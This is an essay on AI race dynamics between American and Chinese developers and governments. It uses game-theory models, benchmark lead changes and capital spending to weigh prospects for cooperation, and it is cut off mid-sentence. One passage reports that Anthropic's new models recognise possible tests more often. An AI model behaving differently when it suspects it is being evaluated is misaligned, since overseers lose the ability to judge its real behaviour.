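# Will competition over advanced AI give way to cooperation among companies and states?

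## What would it mean for cooperation to replace competition in AI?

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. These frontier developers (companies or state projects that train systems at or near the highest capability yet reached) compete for users, money and chips, and the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a tool of national power. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, also warn that the technology is dangerous and call for international cooperation. *Racing* means developing as fast as possible for fear that a rival will get ahead, even if safety suffers. *Pacing* means deliberately holding development to a speed that safety work and institutions can match. Whether the rivals will ever pace together depends on who they are, what they would have to give up, and what each expects the others to do.

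### The parties

AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. According to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), from the Associated Press, the American companies pursue the highest capability with the newest chips and a fast-growing number of data centres, and keep most of their best models closed. US-led restrictions bar China from the most advanced chips, and its companies instead seek wide adoption with cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

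Competition among companies is hard to separate from competition among states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants play out the development of AI. Some games produced races only among companies, and some produced direct races between states, but in most, states raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the players were not governments.

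Chip suppliers have their own interests. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have all earned more revenue from China than from the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and the American chip industry's trade association has publicly warned against export controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, subject to a 25% fee. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think that medium-sized powers without a frontier developer can gain bargaining weight by combining. Their examples are Saudi Arabia with its energy, India with its engineers, and France and Israel with their specialised applications.

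### Five degrees of cooperation

The word "cooperation" covers arrangements that cost the parties very different amounts. In rising order of what a party gives up:

1. Exchanging information. The parties tell each other about accidents, risks and methods of testing. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, as Sisson notes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.
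2. Common safety rules. Everyone tests models in the same way and observes the same precautions, each at its own speed.
3. Agreed limits on pace. The parties hold back together, by anything from a slower schedule to a moratorium.
4. Pooled development. The projects stay separate, but their owners share part of the work or its fruits, such as computing power or access to each other's best models.
5. Merger into one project. The rivals fold their efforts into a single one.

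For cooperation to replace competition in AI, the parties would have to agree at least to limits on pace. They can exchange information and agree on safety rules while still racing. If Beijing and Washington set up a hotline for AI accidents, for example, neither has to delay its next model. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) recommends this kind of cooperation because the United States can have a security interest in it without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, would start with only talks about risks and how to assess them, with no agreement expected at first. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, rates incident notification as the most feasible step after the Trump-Xi summit of September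 2026, followed by common standards, and describes limits on capability as unlikely. Steps that don't limit pace would leave the rivalry in place, though they could still be valuable if they stopped an accident from turning into a war.

A company or state can also cooperate with a rival on some matters while competing on others. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and say that America must protect its lead, but also call for cooperation with China on safety. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes a different mixture in Washington, where the administration has lately attacked international coordination on much of AI governance while accepting more commerce between American and Chinese AI providers.

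### Race or pace: two games

Much of the dispute over whether rivals can coordinate their pace is about which game they are playing. A game here is a table of what each party gets from each combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. That makes it stable, but not necessarily good for anyone.

Take two states, A and B, each choosing to race or to pace. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

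| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by pacing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes a table with this ordering of payoffs to represent the view it opposes. The 4 represents the decisive strategic advantage that advocates of racing have in mind, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

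Now lower that one payoff, for racing while the other side paces, from 4 to 2. Perhaps the prize is smaller than it looked, or perhaps a hurried system might escape its builder's control and ruin the winner along with everyone else. The result is a stag hunt:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a parable of Rousseau's. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but any of them can run off after a rabbit, and then the rest get nothing. In the AI version, A does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is pacing or racing. This gives two equilibria, a good one where both pace and a bad one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

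Suppose state A thinks that state B will pace with probability *p*. On average, pacing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A can expect to do better by pacing if *p* is greater than one half. More generally, the threshold is L/(L + G), where G is what a state gains by pacing rather than racing when its rival paces, and L is what it loses by pacing rather than racing when its rival races.

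Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this structure a trust dilemma and make G large. In their example (reading the payoffs in the order that their argument requires), mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and restraint alone 0. A one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back is then enough to justify restraint. They conclude that verification, or checking that others keep an agreement, could be far from perfect and still suffice. But if the 0 in the second table above becomes −9, because being left behind means subjugation, the game is still a stag hunt and A has to be 91% sure that B will pace before it does the same. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he wrote that a hunter who will starve tonight without food is likely to take the rabbit even if he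 prefers venison and trusts his companions.

Calling the situation a "stag hunt" therefore settles less than people on either side tend to assume, and the main disagreement is over the size of L. Katzke and Futerman think L is small because they expect a race to end in war, loss of control or tyranny at home, which would leave a racing state hardly better off than a defeated one. Someone who thinks that engineers will probably keep control of the AI, and that the loser will have to obey the winner, must think L is large.

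Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum alter the payoffs more cautiously. They doubt that being first brings domination, since a winner may need to be many steps ahead and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to match the payoff for mutual restraint, and note that racing no longer dominates. This is true in the strict sense, but on their numbers a state still never does worse by racing, so the table alone gives it no reason to stop. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further argument that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

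In several recent models, cooperation depends on how the risks of advanced AI compare with the advantage of building it first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a single-shot game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, but conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of the technology exceed the advantage of being first, though the parties may still race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also considers the gap between the rivals, and finds that a race is most likely to be the only stable outcome when they are nearly level. An essay in Lawfare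 argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The last two claims are compatible, because a close contest can raise both the joint value of a truce and each side's temptation to break it.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. This is true in the second table if each state expects the other to show restraint, but not in the first table when the game is played once.

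Both tables also give the two sides the same payoffs, but real states may have different ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whose argument appears in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Because Chinese companies are short of computing power, he says, AI that improves itself beyond human control seems distant to these leaders, who worry more about AI being used to start a mass movement against the Party. Suppose that A has the stag-hunt payoffs of the second table and B has the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs of the first. B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too, so cooperation fails even though only one side has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs.

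### What is the stag?

Babic and Wong, both at the University of Hong Kong, give the best-known popular version of the stag-hunt reading. A race, on their account, is a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and from which neither can easily shut out the other. AI models are the other way round. OpenAI could and did shut out Chinese users, while DeepSeek's openly licensed models can run on anybody's machine without depriving anybody else. Their contrasting case is the drive towards the cliff in *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which the first to swerve loses and two drivers who both keep going both die. (That game is chicken. Set mutual racing at −1 in the first table and the best reply to a racing rival is to give way.)

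The nature of the good doesn't seem enough to determine the payoffs. One more user of a model takes little from the others, but a state has a military lead only while others are behind, and advocates of racing want that lead. For Babic and Wong, the stag, or reward for cooperation, consists of preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other, and sharing the gains of commercial development. Those are good reasons to exchange information and trade, but two states could secure both benefits and still race to build the next model.

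### The security dilemma

Jervis thought the stag hunt was too optimistic a model of international politics. Governments cannot bind their successors, so a state that wants to cooperate today may not want to later, a problem the hunters do not face. States also face what he called the security dilemma, in which much of what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every country with a coast, a colony or overseas trade, whatever the British intended.

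A commentary in the Chinese state-linked Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, describes such a spiral in AI. In its account, Washington sees China's narrowing of the gap as a threat and restricts its access to technology. China responds by building up its own capacity, which Washington treats as a new threat and answers with further restrictions. The commentary blames the United States, as one would expect from its publisher, but the spiral can occur even if both governments want only to be safe. Each can mistake the other's precautions for defection and abandon the cooperative equilibrium of a stag hunt.

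*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of conflict between states. It argues that scholars would learn more by modelling how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority.

### Three ways it could end

Three long-run outcomes are possible. In a lasting rivalry, several developers and states keep competing to have the most capable systems, perhaps with hotlines and shared tests to keep accidents small. In durable cooperation, several independent powers remain and either keep to limits on how fast they develop AI or pool their development, because each does better inside the arrangement than outside it. In absorption, a single company, state or joint body controls frontier AI, which is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

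Absorption can happen through merger or victory. Both end competition, but victory does so by leaving no competitor, and it would be odd to call that cooperation. Even the winning country's citizens might not benefit. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people controlling a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

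### Situation or belief?

One school holds that the rivalry follows from the parties' situation. No authority can make states keep their promises, so a government that would prefer mutual restraint still has to plan for a rival's defection. The article in The Indian Express describes the same problem among companies as well as countries, with competition preventing companies from slowing down and governments from imposing restraint. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, makes the American case in the Associated Press report. He says that China has already refused to slow down and that its AI commitments, unlike Soviet missiles, would be impossible to check. Critics of a moratorium can also point to Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues recount that shortly after a public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the company's chief executive announced a roadmap towards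 building it, with more than $53 billion of investment. The strength of this view is that it explains the rivalry without assuming bad intentions, which implies that a change of leaders would not end it.

The opposing school replies that payoffs are estimates, and that people make them badly. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. It covered the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built and both built, and recommended building, but it omitted the case in which neither did. Official positions on AI have also changed faster than the underlying situation could have. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that America rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for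 U.S.–China Cooperation* describes this as a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) argues that policy can partly change even the structure of the game, because states can alter payoffs, reciprocate, and get better at telling cooperation from cheating.

The reversal at the UN is weaker support than it appears, because a state that embraced cooperation within two years could abandon it just as quickly, as the first school fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more convincingly that if racing is the right response only to a rival who races, a government that declares a race under way may start one. In 2025, they thought no race to human-level general AI had yet begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open-weight.

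## Is there already a race, and who is in it?

Whether anyone is racing depends on why they are hurrying, not just on how fast they progress. We have plenty of data on how fast AI developers are moving and how close together they are. Their motives are harder to establish, and governments' motives are harder still.

### The lead among companies

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) noted that no model has led for anywhere near as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's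 o1 led the longest of the models after GPT-4, for just over three months.

Some of those 17 changes were a company overtaking its own earlier model. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times the record passed from one company to another between GPT-4 and a recent high score of 174. If both counts use the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were of this kind. The leaders' scores are also close enough that measurement error could affect who ranks first. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Epoch scores them at 154.0 and 150.2 respectively, but their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

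Frequent lead changes show that the companies are closely matched, but not that they are racing. Three firms that ignored one another would also trade the lead frequently if each released a better model every few months.

OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence of motive. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 148*, the company declared an internal "code red" and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This was four weeks after GPT-5.1, which had come 14 weeks after GPT-5. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo acknowledged that the extra resources had helped. But a model takes months to train, so the code red can have affected only the last stages of the work. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.2 (152.0) was still below its estimate for Google's model.

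The pattern was similar a year later. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Hydrogen on the 12th, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the 16th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Anthropic also cut Fable's price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge), which made it cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Goel notes in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Eight days later, OpenAI released its new Astra at the same price as Fable. Google offered Carbon at half price until the end of the month.

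Firms in any crowded market cut prices and launch products close together, so none of this proves that AI companies are cutting corners on safety. Goel reports that Anthropic tested the model extensively and judged the high-stakes risks from misalignment to be low. Anthropic also disclosed that its new models identify a situation as a possible test more often than its other recent models did, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. A company under less pressure might have waited until it understood this better, or it might also have decided that the risk was acceptable.

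### The money

In April 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion between them that year, mostly on data centres and chips, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) put the figure at about $750 billion by the end of October. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Over the same year, the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion.

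Investors have objected to this spending. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after reporting its results, but it kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion, and the other three companies kept theirs. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

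For three of the four companies, a simple explanation for this spending is that customers are paying. In the third quarter, Google's cloud sales more than doubled, Microsoft's Azure sales grew by 48% and Amazon's cloud business grew by 39%. A company with customers waiting would build data centres even if it had no rival, so the spending does not prove that these three fear falling behind more than they fear wasting money.

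Meta is a better example of a company in a race. It sells no cloud computing, and its AI app has been slow to catch on. In April its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. The company raised its budget anyway, and in October it told investors it would bet even more aggressively. Lee Sustar, an analyst at Forrester Research, said in April that companies keep making such bets because the potential payoff of AI leadership seems so high.

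### How far ahead is the United States?

Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States. In Epoch's data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap in scores can change quickly. In July 2025 an Alibaba model scored 2.1 points below xAI's Grok 4 (145.3 to 147.4). DeepSeek's release at the start of December scored 9.4 points below Gemini 3 Pro (144.6 to 154.0).

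Edwards and Emberson (2026) later compared open-weight with closed models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They estimate that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so this lag is also a rough guide to China's position. However, China also has closed models such as Qwen4-Max, and both of Epoch's lags depend on release dates, while a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it.

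The difference in computing power is much larger. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl. So a seven-to-one advantage in computing power has produced a lead of some months. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴. The Chinese model used less than a hundredth of the computation, came out four months later and scored only two points lower.

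Following seems to cost far less than leading. A follower knows that what the leader did is possible, and can often learn how from published work or the leader's own product. Catching up at low cost therefore wouldn't show that China could take the lead for the same money.

Spending is similarly unbalanced. American companies spent an estimated $471 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024, and Chinese companies $119 billion, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). China is reportedly preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme for AI infrastructure and data centres. Spread evenly, that is $59 billion a year, less than a twelfth of what four American companies are spending in 2026. Chinese companies will also add their own money.

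Other countries are mostly trying to depend less on America and China. The European Union, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia and several others are investing in what they call sovereign AI, though Al Majalla reports that most of them accept that they will keep depending on one or the other for some time. France has its own developer, Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025, compared with 142.6 for Google's best model that month.

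### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration openly describes AI as a race. Soon after returning to office, President Trump signed an order on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. In July 2025 his administration published an action plan called *Winning the AI Race*, with more than 90 federal measures.

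It is less clear what winning would mean. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard". David Sacks justified selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as a way to win the race. Both men were describing a world that buys American technology. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, instead describes American officials as guided by the belief that the country whose company first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at a human level across most tasks) will hold a decisive strategic advantage. Both views seem to be present in Washington, and they call for different policies.

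Beijing talks less about winning. It has endorsed multilateral oversight at the UN, and it presents open-source AI as inclusive and cooperative. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott points out that sharing models openly also serves China's interests, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 shape technical standards and reduce reliance on American technology. Scott is a former American diplomat, but he dislikes the race metaphor and is not writing as a hawk.

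### The case against calling it a race

Kahl objects to the idea that the race has a single finish line. The United States and China compete in several fields, including the most capable models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards the rest of the world adopts, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one field doesn't automatically bring a lead in another. American companies might keep the best models while Chinese companies sell slightly weaker, cheaper ones around the world and put them into machines. He thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with each country ahead in different areas and no clear winner. He says the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally on many everyday tasks, such as summarising documents or writing routine code.

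Kahl accepts that the United States and China are rivals. An earlier piece he wrote with Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five races between them, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy. If he is right, the United States should prepare for a longer competition and work with China on shared risks while it continues. Cooperation would be easier than in a short race, since neither side would expect to lose everything by coming second.

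Scott questions whether there could be a finish line at all. The space race had public milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, so everyone could see who got there first. AI improves continuously, and researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI, so people may realise only gradually that it has arrived. This is a good argument against expecting an obvious moment of victory, but a weaker one against a decisive lead, because an army can gain an overwhelming advantage without anyone being able to say exactly when it did.

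The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, says he is sceptical only of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He wants America to expand its electricity supply, revive its manufacturing and work out how companies and workers can use AI. Otherwise, he warns, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

China's conduct gives these sceptics some support. Its companies sell their models cheaply. Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, against $40 for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They also publish widely, and have found users among China's trading partners in Africa and Asia. The Cairo Review essay adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, have little or no connection to the military, and concentrate on civilian uses.

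China may emphasise spreading AI because it wants to, or because it lacks the chips to do anything else. Al Majalla's account supports the second explanation, reporting that China turned to efficient research and domestic computing after struggling to get leading-edge chips. If so, its priorities could change when the shortage ends. The planned data centres don't show which explanation is right, because a country needs them both to train frontier models and to serve ordinary users. The fact that the companies are civilian doesn't settle much either, since OpenAI and Anthropic are also private companies and American officials still count their models as a national advantage.

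### A story that comes true

The worry that declaring a race might start one predates Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs warned that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, not that the country would fall behind.

The Cairo Review essay describes how this could have happened between the United States and China. Researchers worried about misuse of AI proposed controlling it through computing hardware. Around 2021 and 2022, the focus shifted from misuse in general to China, and officials combined the idea with a separate interest in "choke point" technologies. The United States then restricted chip exports in October 2022, and Huawei began rebuilding China's chip supply chain. The essay calls the resulting arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to the essay, the danger will grow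 as either side nears AGI, because neither will be sure how close the other is. A government that believes AGI would bring a decisive advantage might attack the other's data centres first, or move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from.

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that AI companies emphasise the Chinese threat to delay regulation for as long as possible, to gain an advantage at home or to benefit from geopolitical conflict. That is a reason to give less weight to what companies say about China, though their warnings could still be correct.

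The view that the race is a self-fulfilling prophecy explains much about the two governments but little about the companies. A better product from Google could alarm OpenAI even if nobody there thought AI would lead to world domination. If fear of a Chinese lead caused the American restrictions, and the restrictions caused China's drive for its own chips, then both countries now have real programmes to worry about. In a stag hunt, talk of a race makes each side think its rival is less likely to hold back. Friendlier talk might reverse that, but each government would also want to see the other's programmes change.

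### Do the governments behave as if they were racing?

The American policies described in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) come close to the definition of racing, though Arbel and Tokson, who wrote it, think the contest with China is neither a race nor worth running. These policies give up safety information for speed in the name of beating a rival. One of Trump's first acts was to rescind his predecessor's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies, and the action plan called for removing barriers to innovation.

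Both governments have also become more guarded. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Al Majalla reports. A month later Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some of China's advanced AI. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, partly because so many leading models were open. That reason is now weaker.

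Another of their reasons, low government investment, still holds in the United States. Al Majalla puts directly obligated federal AI contracts in 2026 at just over $7 billion, about 1% of what the four largest corporate spenders plan for the year. Washington has also approved the H200 sales to China, which Kahl reads as a bet that "good enough" chips will bring in revenue and reinforce American standards without endangering the American lead. Someone who believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the rest would be unlikely to make that bet.

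### A contest for what?

The parties could be competing for market share, for general national power or for a decisive lead, and what they lose if a rival succeeds differs in each case. A company that loses market share loses revenue, but can win customers back with its next model. A state that falls behind in general national power has less influence and a weaker army, but it remains a state and can still bargain. The loser faces permanent subordination only in a contest for a decisive lead. That is also the only case where the large penalty for being left behind, which makes restraint so hard to justify in a stag hunt, clearly applies.

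Companies are clearly competing for market share, which explains the price cuts, the frequent model releases and much of the spending. The United States and China are also competing for general national power, and by 2026 both governments were funding that competition, restricting access to help them compete, or considering such steps. There is less evidence of a race for a decisive lead, and it consists mainly of what some American officials and company leaders say they believe. The US government's chip sales and small direct spending suggest otherwise, and there is little sign that China's leaders share the belief. No company or country has such a lead now. The top model typically keeps its place for seven weeks, and open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within about four months.

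Short leads could still become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates models, found that Anthropic's internal models had roughly doubled the company's pace of progress, though with many uncertainties, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its rival, and each doubles its pace when it reaches a certain level of capability. The rival, still moving at the old pace, reaches that level four months after the leader. In those four months the leader makes what used to be eight months of progress. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. If the rival also has less computing power, and so gains less speed from the same tools, it will fall more than four months behind.

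## Why would anyone race toward something they think dangerous?

A developer can know exactly how dangerous its work is and still give up safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a small mathematical model. Every team in the model understands the risk and wants to avoid disaster, but competition can still push the winner to drop most of its precautions.

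### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and the losers' precautions make no difference. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

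Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the strongest team leads the second by *d*. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the more care it takes, the easier it is to overtake. To beat a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team gets 1 − *e* when it does, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

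*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or, rearranged, *s* > *d*/*e*.

A leader will lose its place if it takes more care than *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the hostility. It has no reason to take less care, because it wins at that level anyway. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give the leader's safety level as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
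| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 1 | none |

The second team loses the race in every row. At a hostility of 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the second team 0.2. If both had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and their payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. So the second team's readiness to skip precautions more than halves its own payoff. But unless the second team can convincingly promise to stay behind, the leader has to assume that it won't.

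If the lead is zero, the leader in the model takes no safety precautions, however mild the hostility, and disaster is certain. That result is too extreme to take literally, because in the model the smallest cut in safety breaks a tie, whereas a real developer that skips one test can't count on winning. The general point, that a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions, is more believable. It's also worrying, because the top AI model usually keeps its place for about seven weeks.

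"Hostility" is a slightly misleading name, because *e* is the ratio of what a team would lose if a rival won to what it would lose in a disaster. A team that detests its rival still has low hostility in this sense if it expects a disaster to kill everybody. Most of the later argument over whether racing is rational concerns the size of this ratio.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. The larger µ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on capability rather than corner-cutting. The table shows the results of their formulas for µ = 2 and full hostility.

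| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill level and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more competitors. For example, with hostility at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

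More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Suppose such a team cuts its safety by one percentage point. This raises its chance of winning by only 1/µ points, because in most cases the cut doesn't change who wins. But it also makes the AI more dangerous in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. By contrast, a team that knows it is just behind can tell what a cut would achieve.

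The risk doesn't always rise as teams learn more. With two teams, µ = 1 and a hostility of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's, though it is lower still if neither knows even its own.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that openness will calm a race, since every developer can see from public benchmarks how close the next one is. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. For an agreement on safety, developers mainly need to know whether their rivals are keeping their precautions, and they could in principle show one another that without revealing everything about their capabilities.

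### The prize of a decisive advantage

Companies competing for customers have some reason to cut corners, but they have much more if they or their governments believe that the winner will dominate everyone else. In the 2013 model, this belief pushes hostility towards 1, which raises the chance of disaster that a leader 0.2 ahead will accept from 60% to 80%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the argument for racing into four premises: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is already racing or probably will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in these terms in 2024, writing that the free world's survival was at stake. That same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use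 AI for "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The premise about decisive advantage is demanding. Katzke and Futerman point out that the leap in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or step in to stop it. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since even a much weaker country is hard to dominate if it can still destroy the winner's cities. People who accept the premise usually answer that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous.

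Some people who take the dangers seriously also favor speed because researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them, and because those systems could do part of the research. If so, slowing down would delay safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is the best available for only half as long, so researchers learn less at every level. A second reply is that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails one. I find the second reply stronger.

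### RAND's two models

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has published two models of a race between states. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

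Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

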